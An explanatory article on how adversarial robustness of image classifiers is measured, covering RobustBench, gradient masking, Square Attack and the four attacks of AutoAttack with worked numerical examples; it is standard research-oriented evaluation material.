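# Square Attack in AutoAttack and RobustBench

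## What does a robust accuracy score measure, and why can it be too high?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to mislead it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard, with a collection of downloadable models, that has become a standard public record of robustness for image classifiers. It ranks models by robust accuracy, a percentage obtained by running AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. Three of the attacks follow the model's gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's output scores. To understand what a gradient-free attack adds, one needs to know what robust accuracy measures and why, when it is wrong, it is almost always too high.

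### Adversarial examples and threat models

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) gave adversarial examples their name. It reported that a non-random change too small to see could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction, and that other networks with different layers or training data tended to misclassify the same altered images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described these changes as small but "intentionally worst-case". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) shows how much intention matters with the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but an adversary who searches for one may find it quickly.

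The threat model defines which changes to an image count as "small". It consists of a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a limit ε on that size. An adversarial example is an image changed within this limit so that the classifier gives it a wrong label.

The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. CIFAR-10, the dataset behind the most-cited RobustBench scores, contains color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel). The l∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Ordinary image files store brightness in whole levels from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower every one of the 3,072 values by up to 8 levels at the same time. A red value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

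The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and RobustBench limits it to 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Within this limit, an attacker could change a single color value by about 127 levels, or every value in the image by 2.3 levels. The two threat models permit quite different attacks, so a robustness score means little unless its norm and ε are reported with it.

Croce and colleagues took these limits from earlier literature, which chose them so that any allowed change should leave the true label the same. Real attackers may not respect these limits. Carlini and colleagues call the setting "highly limited" but argue that a model that fails in it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

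### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. Leaving the image alone counts as an allowed change, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

Checking every image the attacker could produce is infeasible. Even if the attacker could use only whole brightness levels, a value well away from black and white would have 17 permitted settings, and a photograph with 3,072 such values would have roughly 10 to the power 3,780 versions to check. Croce and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows.

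In practice, people run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. If the model mislabels 130 of 1,000 test images from the start, and the attack finds adversarial examples for another 370, the score is 50%. Anyone can confirm the 500 failures by running the model on the images. For each of the other 500, the attack tried hundreds or thousands of points out of an enormous set and found no adversarial example, but some of these images may have one that the search missed. True robust accuracy on this test set is therefore at most 50%, and it could be 30% or even zero.

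An attack thus gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a high score may come from a strong defense or a weak attack, and that readers cannot tell which from the score alone. Running several attacks on the same images partly solves this problem. An image counts as broken if any of the attacks succeeds, so adding an attack can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

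Certified methods give a lower bound on true robust accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) explains that a verifier tries to prove that the correct class keeps the highest score everywhere in the allowed set, and that the share of correctly labeled images with such a proof is the lower bound. These bounds are often far below the true value, especially for networks not trained for certification, so RobustBench reports only upper bounds.

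### One step of PGD

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss, a number that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct class, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the image. The gradient contains one entry for each of the 3,072 values: positive if raising the value would raise the loss, negative if lowering it would. In the l∞ version each step is

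x_next = Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)) )

where x is the current image, y the correct label, L the loss, α the step size and Π the projection, which returns any value that has left the allowed set to the nearest point inside it.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used ε = 8 and α = 2 on CIFAR-10, both in brightness levels. If a red value was 100 in the original photograph, its allowed range is 92 to 108. If earlier steps have raised it to 107 and its gradient entry is positive, PGD adds 2 to get 109, and the projection sets it back to 108. A green value that began at 60 and is now 57 has a negative entry, so PGD lowers it to 55. That is inside its range, so the projection leaves it unchanged. A value whose entry is exactly zero does not move. If all 3,072 entries are zero at the starting point, the attack never leaves it.

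PGD usually starts at a random point inside the allowed set, and running it again from another random point is called a restart. Restarts and extra steps do not guarantee that PGD reaches the highest loss, because a neural network's loss surface has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and found peaks of very similar height. They conjectured from this that an attacker using only gradients would not do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist.

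### Adversarial training and a first look at the gap

The same procedure can serve as a defense. Adversarial training runs an attack on each batch of training images and then adjusts the network so that it labels the altered images correctly. In symbols it looks for network weights θ that minimize the average, over training images, of the largest loss an allowed change δ can cause:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

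Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on adversarial examples produced with a fast one-step method. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of PGD for the inner maximum. The resulting CIFAR-10 network labeled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. The same network scored 56.1% under the one-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. An evaluation that stopped at the one-step attack would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points.

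More PGD steps and restarts also lowered the measured accuracy of their network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps and 89.3% after 100 steps with 20 restarts.

Adversarial training is limited by the attack it uses. The loss PGD finds within the allowed set is a lower bound on the highest loss possible there, and Melis and colleagues observe that networks trained this way can still fail against stronger attacks. The method has still held up well, and most of the defenses discussed below did much worse.

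### What the attacker can see

PGD requires the gradient, and only some attackers can compute it. Carlini and colleagues distinguish several levels of access:

- A white-box attacker knows the whole model, weights included, and can compute any gradient.
- A score-based black-box attacker can submit images and read the score or probability of each class. A small change in a score reveals whether an alteration helped.
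- A decision-based attacker, also known as a hard-label attacker, receives only the winning label, and so learns nothing from an alteration until the label flips.

Attacks with less information about the model generally need more computation. Carlini and colleagues estimate that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at ε = 8/255 usually converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries.

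RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle in security, which holds that a defense should work even when the adversary knows how it works. The assumption also makes the result more general, since a model that withstood every white-box attack would also withstand every black-box attack.

### Gradient obfuscation

A model can have adversarial examples but gradients that are useless for finding them. This is called gradient obfuscation, or gradient masking, and it makes white-box attacks that rely on gradients, such as PGD, fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

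A robust accuracy score can be too high without anyone intending it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) examines a published CIFAR-10 model whose raw output scores were so large that its probability for the correct class was almost exactly 1. This made the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual loss, so small that computer arithmetic rounded nearly every entry to zero, and PGD barely changed the input images. Dividing all the output scores by a constant doesn't change the model's decisions, but it restored enough of the gradient for PGD to give a much lower and more accurate score.

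In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made a systematic case that gradient masking can make defenses look more robust than they are. They reserved the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by a defense's own design, and found three kinds.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, typically because the defense contains an operation without a useful derivative. For example, thermometer encoding replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 at ten levels becomes 1111110000. The output jumps at certain brightness levels and is flat in between, so ordinary gradient descent has no useful gradient to follow. The designers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy at ε = 0.031 (about 8 brightness levels) under their own white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding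 when computing the output but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that randomize the input or the network at test time. For example, stochastic activation pruning switches off randomly selected neurons on every run, so a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues combined the gradients of ten random runs at every step and reduced the defense's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031.

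**Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur when a defense feeds its output back through a network many times, making the computation extremely deep. PixelDefend does this with a generative model to "purify" an image before classification. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier, and dismissed an attack on the complete system as too difficult. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient of the purification step and reduced accuracy to 9%.

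The three examples come from a survey of nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially, with an attack that succeeded on 45% of MNIST digits. Each attack stayed within the threat model that the defense's designers had chosen. The other two defenses were both forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up. Nine papers from one year cannot establish how common the problem is today, but they leave little doubt that competent researchers and reviewers could miss it.

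### When a black-box attack wins

The published results for thermometer encoding, one of the broken defenses, already contained a sign that its white-box score was too high. The defense kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% under a transfer attack, which uses less knowledge of the model because it reuses adversarial examples built on a different network.

Athalye and colleagues listed several signs of obfuscated gradients, including black-box attacks that beat white-box attacks, one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, and random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient descent finds none. Carlini and colleagues recommended checking that white-box attacks do better than black-box attacks, and treating the opposite result as strong evidence of gradient masking.

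A white-box attacker has strictly more information than a black-box attacker and can always ignore the weights and send the same queries, so the best white-box attack must break every image that any black-box attack breaks. If PGD fails on an image and a black-box attack then succeeds, the model was never robust on that image. PGD failed either because the gradients were misleading or because it used them poorly.

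When a black-box attack outperforms a white-box attack, the result is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model's gradients are at fault. A white-box attack is certain to do at least as well only if it is the best possible one, and a real PGD run with a badly chosen step size can do worse than a black-box attack even when the gradients are good. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to examine the images on which only the black-box attack succeeded and find out why the white-box attack missed them. They also recommend comparing the attacks image by image, since two attacks can leave the same overall accuracy but break different images.

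The check remains in use. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) applied a gradient-free attack alongside white-box attacks to look for masking in kernel machines, models that classify an input by its similarity to training examples.

A check that finds no problem is less informative than one that does, because gradient-free attacks can also fail. Carlini and colleagues found that the gradient-free attacks available in 2019 did badly against randomized models, and a defense that makes its output scores less precise can deprive a score-based attack of the information it needs. Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect that some completely ineffective defenses would pass all of it. For that reason they put more weight on adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defense under test,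 though even these can miss adversarial examples that a later attack finds.

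## Why test a classifier with an attack that uses no gradients?

A black-box attack can expose a misleading white-box score only if it finds adversarial examples that PGD missed. Before 2019, black-box attacks were rarely good enough to do this. They needed very many queries, and some succeeded much less often than white-box attacks. Most score-based attacks also estimated the gradient from the model's scores, so they could fail on the same models as PGD. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) proposed an attack that neither computes nor estimates a gradient.

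### How Square Attack works

Square Attack is a form of random search, an optimization method from the 1960s that makes random changes and keeps those that help. It judges a change by the margin loss:

margin = score of the correct class − highest score of any wrong class

The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any wrong class, so scores of 6.1 and 4.0 give a margin of 2.1. Once the margin falls below zero, the classifier gives a wrong label. PGD and Square Attack both search for an input that the classifier mislabels, PGD by raising the loss and Square Attack by lowering the margin.

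Under an l∞ limit the attack runs as follows:

1. It covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe it raises or lowers each color channel by the full ε, choosing the sign at random.
2. It picks a square at a random position. For each color channel it draws one sign and sets every value in the square to the original value plus or minus ε.
3. It queries the model and keeps the new square only if the margin is strictly lower than the best so far.
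4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, with smaller and smaller squares, until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

If the first squares cover 30% of a CIFAR-10 image, they are 18 pixels wide. They shrink to 12 pixels at the first reduction and to single pixels by the end.

Andriushchenko and colleagues used only the extreme values because successful l∞ attacks usually change almost every value by the maximum allowed. They chose squares because most image classifiers begin with convolutional filters, which process an image in small square patches.

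The l2 version needs a different update because all the changes share one budget. It picks two windows at random, cancels the existing change in one, and uses the freed budget for a larger change in the other.

### Descending a staircase

Suppose an attacker can change a single value in an image by up to 8 levels in either direction. Call the change x, and suppose the model's scores give these margins:

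| Change x | Margin |
|---|---|
| −8 up to 2 | 3 |
| 2 up to 4 | 2 |
| 4 up to 6 | 1 |
| 6 to 8 | −1 |

Any change of 6 or more produces an adversarial example. The margin is constant on each level of this staircase, so its gradient is zero on the levels and undefined at the three edges. If the individual scores are also constant on each level, so is cross-entropy. PGD started at x = 0 therefore never moves. A restart helps only if the random starting point is 6 or above, which has a probability of one in eight.

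Random search might proceed like this:

| Current x | Random step | Proposed x | Margin there | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 | 3 | no |
| 0 | +3 | 3 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 3 | no |
| 3 | +2 | 5 | 1 | yes |
| 5 | +2.5 | 7.5 | −1 | yes, and the label is now wrong |

Each decision only requires comparing two margins, but the steps have to be long enough to change the margin. From x = 0, any step shorter than 2 leaves the margin at 3 and is rejected, because the rule doesn't accept ties. Square Attack largely avoids this problem by moving values from one end of their allowed range to the other. It would try x = 8 almost immediately if x were the only value to change, and it can lower the margin one square at a time when there are thousands of values.

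Random search can't improve an image when every candidate gets the same score. If a classifier returns 1 for the winning class and 0 for every other class, the margin stays at exactly 1 until the label flips, so Square Attack rejects every square and keeps its original stripes. Each later query is the same striped image with one square repainted, and the attack succeeds only if one of these images happens to be misclassified. The same thing happens if the attacker sees only probabilities that computer arithmetic has rounded to exactly 1 and 0.

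Milder rounding of the scores can also hide small improvements, which are probably most of what small squares produce late in a run. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe their attack as unaffected by gradient masking, and its algorithm supports that claim. The attack can still fail against a model whose scores are uninformative.

### A staircase in a trained network

A well-known MNIST model has a loss surface much like this example. Mądry and colleagues trained it with l∞ PGD at ε = 0.3, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They noticed that its first layer essentially turns each image into three copies, cut off at different brightness thresholds. Tramèr and Boneh showed in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) how these thresholds mislead l2 attacks.

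The important filters in the first layer output zero until a pixel's value exceeds about 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are black or white. An l∞ attack can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, so it rarely switches a filter on or off. Within that limit, the loss is fairly flat but smooth, and PGD can follow its gradient.

An l2 attack can concentrate its budget on a few pixels. At ε = 2.5, it could turn six pixels from black to white, well past both thresholds. But the filters have zero gradient at a black pixel, so PGD can't use their gradients to choose which pixels to change. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around individual images and found that it resembled a step function. They objected that an earlier explanation, the small size of the model's gradients, would not explain why gradient attacks work well on the same model under an l∞ limit.

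*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) tested its own model of this type on 1,000 test images at an l2 limit of 2. The model kept 78.1% accuracy under PGD but only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, a decision-based attack that ignores gradients. The paper also found a strong correlation between threshold filters and vulnerability to gradient-free attacks in models trained by other methods.

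Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the Mądry model in l2 with PGD, Square Attack and three other black-box attacks. PGD had 1, 10 or 100 restarts. The black-box attacks had 10,000 queries per image, and Square Attack used a single run. The table shows the robust accuracy left by each attack:

| Attack | ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 run | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 restarts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
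| PGD, 100 restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At ε = 2.5, an evaluator who used only PGD with 100 restarts would have measured the model's robust accuracy as 36.0%, when it was at most 2.4%. Chance does not explain a gap this large, since the standard deviation across ten runs of Square Attack with different random seeds at ε = 2 was 1.4 percentage points. The accuracy measured with PGD was still falling as restarts increased, so more restarts would probably have narrowed the gap.

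This experiment shows that adversarial training can produce misleading gradients without anyone designing them. It does not undermine the original claim for the model, since Mądry and colleagues had trained it to resist l∞ attacks. Tramèr and Boneh also found misleading gradients when they trained MNIST models against l∞, l1 and l2 attacks together (l1 limits the sum of the absolute changes). One model kept 75.7% accuracy under l2 PGD but only 59.7% under the Boundary Attack, even though its training had included l2 PGD.

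### Why estimating the gradient may not help

The other black-box attacks in the table did much worse than Square Attack, although none of them had access to the model's gradients either. Many score-based attacks use finite differences, which estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the loss responds. For value j the estimate is

ĝⱼ = ( L(x + δeⱼ) − L(x) ) / δ

where δ is a small number and eⱼ means that only value j changes. On the staircase above, with x = 0 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 3 at both points, so the estimate is zero. The attack has spent queries to recover the same useless gradient that PGD gets directly.

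A decision tree's output is constant within each region of the input space. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested ZOO, a finite-difference attack, on XGBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees. ZOO's gradient estimates were close to zero inside each region, and because the attack used only their signs, its updates were effectively random noise.

A larger δ can help. On the staircase, a finite difference with δ = 3 compares a margin of 3 with a margin of 2 and correctly points to the right. Attacks that use finite differences do not always fail when PGD does. In the MNIST experiment, Bandits, which is one of these attacks, slightly outperformed PGD with 100 restarts at the two larger limits.

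SignHunter did poorly for a different reason. To stay within the l2 limit, it spread its changes evenly over all 784 pixels. At ε = 2.5, each pixel could change by only about 0.09, so no black pixel could reach the 0.3 threshold. An attack that uses no gradients can still fail because it searches the wrong part of the allowed set.

The difference between estimating gradients and searching at random also matters when checking new models for gradient masking. Yadav and colleagues used SPSA, which estimates the gradient by changing all input values at once in random directions. It was weaker than PGD on most of their kernel machines, and they took this to confirm that there was no gradient masking. Since SPSA can fail on the same flat surfaces as PGD, a weak result from random search would have been better evidence. SPSA did reveal masking in one type of model, the Laplace RFC.

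### Logit pairing

A loss surface with too many peaks can also mislead PGD. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed several defenses that constrain a network's logits, the class scores it produces before converting them to probabilities. Clean Logit Pairing (CLP) trains the network to give similar logits to pairs of unaltered images, and Logit Squeezing (LSQ) penalizes large logits. Neither requires generating adversarial examples during training, which takes a lot of computation.

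In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own CLP and LSQ models because the originals were not public. They found distorted loss surfaces with many local peaks. For some images, PGD reached a high enough loss only from a few starting points. They tuned PGD's step size and number of steps, then ran it with up to 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

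Andriushchenko and colleagues later ran Square Attack once on the same models, with up to 20,000 queries per image. The l∞ limits were 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10, twice the usual limit for the latter. The following table combines the results from the two papers:

| Model | PGD, default settings, 1 run | PGD, tuned, 1 run | PGD, tuned, many restarts | Square Attack, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
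| CLP, MNIST | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| LSQ, MNIST | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| CLP, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| LSQ, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

The MNIST results are strong evidence for Square Attack. A single run did nearly as well as PGD with 10,000 restarts on CLP, and better on LSQ. Each PGD run took 200 steps, so 10,000 restarts could take two million gradient computations per image, a hundred times Square Attack's query limit.

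The CIFAR-10 results are less impressive. The Square Attack paper compares its single run with PGD at default settings, which makes the improvement on LSQ look large (27.0% to 7.2%), but one tuned PGD run of 400 steps had already reached 7.0%. Much of that model's apparent robustness came from badly chosen PGD settings, which an evaluator could have discovered without a black-box attack.

SPSA, which estimates gradients by finite differences, did poorly on the MNIST models. Mosbach and colleagues ran it once and measured robust accuracies of 44.8% for CLP and 54.1% for LSQ, well above the results of one tuned PGD run. Even an accurate estimate of the local gradient only leads toward a nearby peak in the loss. Square Attack changes a whole region of the image at once, so it can jump across a dip in the loss that would stop a gradient attack. It can still get stuck if no single square lowers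 the margin, which may be why it left the CIFAR-10 LSQ model with 7.2% robust accuracy.

### Models that had already survived many attacks

Models that many researchers have tried to break are a harder test for an attack than weak defenses are. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore ran the l∞ attack on two standard robust MNIST models at ε = 0.3. One was the Mądry model, and the other was trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. They used 50 restarts of up to 20,000 queries each.

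| Model | Best previous result | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 88.13% | 88.25% |
| TRADES | 93.33% | 92.58% |

A lower figure means a stronger attack, so Square Attack set a new record on TRADES, by 75 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, and missed the record on Mądry by 12. The previous records came from white-box attacks, in a competition that set no limit on computation. Square Attack also needed a lot of computation here, since 50 restarts allow up to a million queries per image. But it matched the best white-box attacks without using the gradients they depend on, and Croce and Hein later found it similarly strong on other MNIST models.

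### One attack for many models

Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that Square Attack can evaluate robustness "without introducing adaptive attacks designed for each model separately". This would be valuable because adaptive attacks take expertise and time, and their quality depends on who designs them. Square Attack has one main setting, the size of the first squares, and changing it had little effect on the attack's success in tests on an ImageNet model.

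The strongest additional example is post-averaging, a defense that averages a network's outputs over randomly chosen points around the image. Under PGD at ε = 8/255, its robust accuracy appeared to be 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on ImageNet. Square Attack reduced these figures to 15.8% and 0.4% without being adapted to the averaging. PGD was applied in a straightforward way, so the comparison doesn't show how well a white-box attack adapted to the defense would have done.

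A ready-made attack is also convenient for models without ordinary gradients. The units of a spiking neural network either fire or stay silent, so a gradient-based attack has to approximate the missing derivative. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that a poor choice of approximation can make these networks look more robust than they are. Its evaluation includes Square Attack, which doesn't need an approximation.

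The experiments support the claim that one general attack can expose several quite different failures of PGD, but testing a defense that returns only coarse scores would still require an adaptive attack.

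## How does AutoAttack run its four attacks and combine their results?

Square Attack is weaker than PGD on many models whose gradients are informative. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, it leaves 53.1% robust accuracy, while a good version of PGD leaves 44.8%. A single procedure for evaluating every model therefore needs both kinds of attack.

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to evaluate defenses without fresh tuning for each one. They had found that even papers that tried to follow the checklist of Carlini and colleagues could overestimate robustness, and they blamed the lack of such a protocol. AutoAttack runs APGD-CE, APGD-T, FAB-T and Square Attack, in that order and with fixed settings. The user supplies the model, the labeled images, the norm and ε.

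### An automatic step size

Ordinary PGD's results depend heavily on its step size, as the logit pairing models showed. Croce and Hein add that PGD does not account for how many steps remain or whether recent steps have helped. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with long steps to explore the allowed set and shortens them when progress slows.

The first step size is 2ε, which is 16 brightness levels at ε = 8/255 and spans the whole allowed range. APGD also adds momentum, so that each move keeps part of the previous one:

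z = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 (z − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

η is the current step size, and Π is the same projection as in PGD. For example, a red value might be 100 in the original photograph, 96 one step ago and 92 now. If its gradient entry is positive, the full step would take it to 108. APGD moves it three quarters of the way, adding 12, and then adds a quarter of the last change of −4, which is −1, so the new value is 103.

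In a run of 100 iterations, APGD reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at one of these checkpoints if either of the following is true:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

APGD keeps the 16-level step after the first checkpoint only if at least 17 of the first 22 steps raised the loss. The other condition detects runs that cycle between the same points, where many steps raise the loss but none raises it above the previous highest value. Whenever APGD halves the step, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. If it halves the step at each of the first four checkpoints, the step is one brightness level after iteration 70.

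Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for l∞ robustness. Each attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, with APGD leaving 54.0% robust accuracy and the best single version of PGD leaving 54.8%. Much of the benefit comes from not having to find the right step size, which differed from model to model.

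On most of the models where APGD lost, PGD did best with a constant step size of 2ε, an extreme setting that worked badly on other models. Croce and Hein suspect that these defenses distort the loss surface, which a better step-size rule can't fix, and that PGD with such long steps works as an "informed random search".

### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

It also can't help when the gradient is zero. The CIFAR-10 model with enormous output scores, the earlier example of accidental gradient masking, comes from Atzmon and colleagues (2019). It labels 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, and APGD-CE at ε = 0.031 lowers that only to 79.67%.

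The gradient of cross-entropy explains why. If z stands for the model's logits and p for its probabilities, then

∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ

where y is the correct class and the sum runs over the wrong classes. When p_y is almost 1, the factor 1 − p_y and all the other probabilities are almost 0, and so is the whole gradient.

Suppose a model gives the correct class a score of 6 and the other two classes scores of 4 and 1. The correct class then has a probability of about 0.88, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 reduces the runner-up's probability to about e^−2,000, which computers ordinarily store as zero.

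Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, to avoid this problem:

DLR(x, y) = − ( z_y − highest wrong score ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

The numerator is the margin that Square Attack also uses. The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest class scores. In the example, the margin is 2 and the gap is 5, so the loss is −0.4. Multiplying every score by 1,000 raises the margin to 2,000 and the gap to 5,000, so the loss is still −0.4. Adding a constant to every score also leaves the loss unchanged. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest score.

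DLR removes the effect of scale, but its gradient is still zero where the scores are flat. On the staircase in the previous section, it would be constant on every level, just as cross-entropy is.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which pushes the image toward one chosen wrong class t:

Targeted DLR(x, y) = − ( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

If the target were the third-ranked class and the denominator were still z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎, the numerator and denominator would be equal, and the loss would stay at −1 however the image changed. The new denominator avoids this by averaging the third and fourth scores, so it requires at least four classes.

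APGD-T, which combines APGD with this loss, reduces the Atzmon model's robust accuracy to 41.16%. These are the results of all four attacks on the model:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.30% |
| APGD-CE | 79.67% |
| APGD-T | 41.16% |
| FAB-T | 40.73% |
| Square Attack | 47.99% |
| All four combined | 40.22% |

Using only APGD-CE would have overstated this model's robustness by more than 39 percentage points. The model's designers reported 43.17%, which is within three points of AutoAttack's result.

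The example is a stronger argument against cross-entropy than for DLR. The older CW loss of Carlini and Wagner uses the margin without dividing it. When Croce and Hein ran PGD with the CW loss on the same model, it reduced accuracy to 40.21%, compared with 44.50% for untargeted DLR. They argue for DLR based on its worst results across all 43 models. CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR on some models and never more than 5 points better.

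### Nine targets instead of one

An untargeted attack pushes the image toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, which may not be the easiest one to reach. APGD-T runs once for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10 but just nine of 999 on ImageNet, where only the untargeted attacks, APGD-CE and Square Attack, can push toward the other 990.

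Targeting made APGD with DLR much stronger on some models. Accuracy for Kim and Wang's CIFAR-10 defense was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. The targeted attack gave lower accuracy for 35 of 36 models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It used nine runs and the untargeted attack used five, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

Targeting mostly weakened the attack on MNIST, but Croce and Hein accepted this because Square Attack was stronger there than both APGD-T and FAB-T.

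### FAB-T

APGD searches for any adversarial example inside the allowed set. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier predict another class. AutoAttack counts this as a success only if the change is within ε.

FAB-T approximates the decision boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, using the gradient of the difference between their scores. Suppose the correct class leads the target by 2.1 and the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to 100. If the lead fell linearly, changing every color value by 0.021 in the right direction would bring it to zero. That is about 5.4 brightness levels, within a limit of 8. Because the network is not linear, FAB-T recomputes the approximation at each new point.

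Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 multiplies both the lead and its gradient by 1,000, so the estimate stays at 0.021. This explains how FAB-T could do well on the Atzmon model without DLR. But FAB-T still needs the gradients of the scores, so it fails when the scores change only in steps, because the gradient is zero between the jumps.

The original, untargeted FAB computes a gradient for every class at every iteration, which takes too much time and memory on ImageNet. FAB-T considers one target class at a time. Like APGD-T, it runs 100 iterations for each of nine targets.

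### Square Attack stops before its smallest squares

Square Attack, which repaints random squares and keeps those that lower the margin, comes last. AutoAttack gives it one run of 5,000 queries per image. The first squares cover a fraction p = 0.8 of the image, much more than the 0.3 in the earlier CIFAR-10 example. The side of a square is √(p · w²), rounded to the nearest whole number, where w is the width of the image. For a 32 by 32 image the first side is

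√(0.8 × 1,024) = √819.2 ≈ 28.6, or 29 pixels

The attack then halves p at fixed points. Andriushchenko and colleagues set these at 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries for a run of 10,000, and rescaled them for shorter runs. AutoAttack stops after 5,000 queries but keeps the schedule for 10,000, as Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) confirm in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*. It therefore halves p six times and ends with squares 4 pixels wide.

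Torchattacks, an attack library whose version of Square Attack cites the AutoAttack repository, adds a halving at 500 queries to the published timetable. With that addition and no rescaling, a run of 5,000 queries includes seven halvings and ends with a side of 3.

| Queries | Side, published timetable | Side, with the extra halving |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 29 | 29 |
| 11 to 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 51 to 200 | 14 | 14 |
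| 201 to 500 | 10 | 10 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 10 | 7 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 7 | 5 |
| 2,001 to 4,000 | 5 | 4 |
| 4,001 to 5,000 (end of the run) | 4 | 3 |
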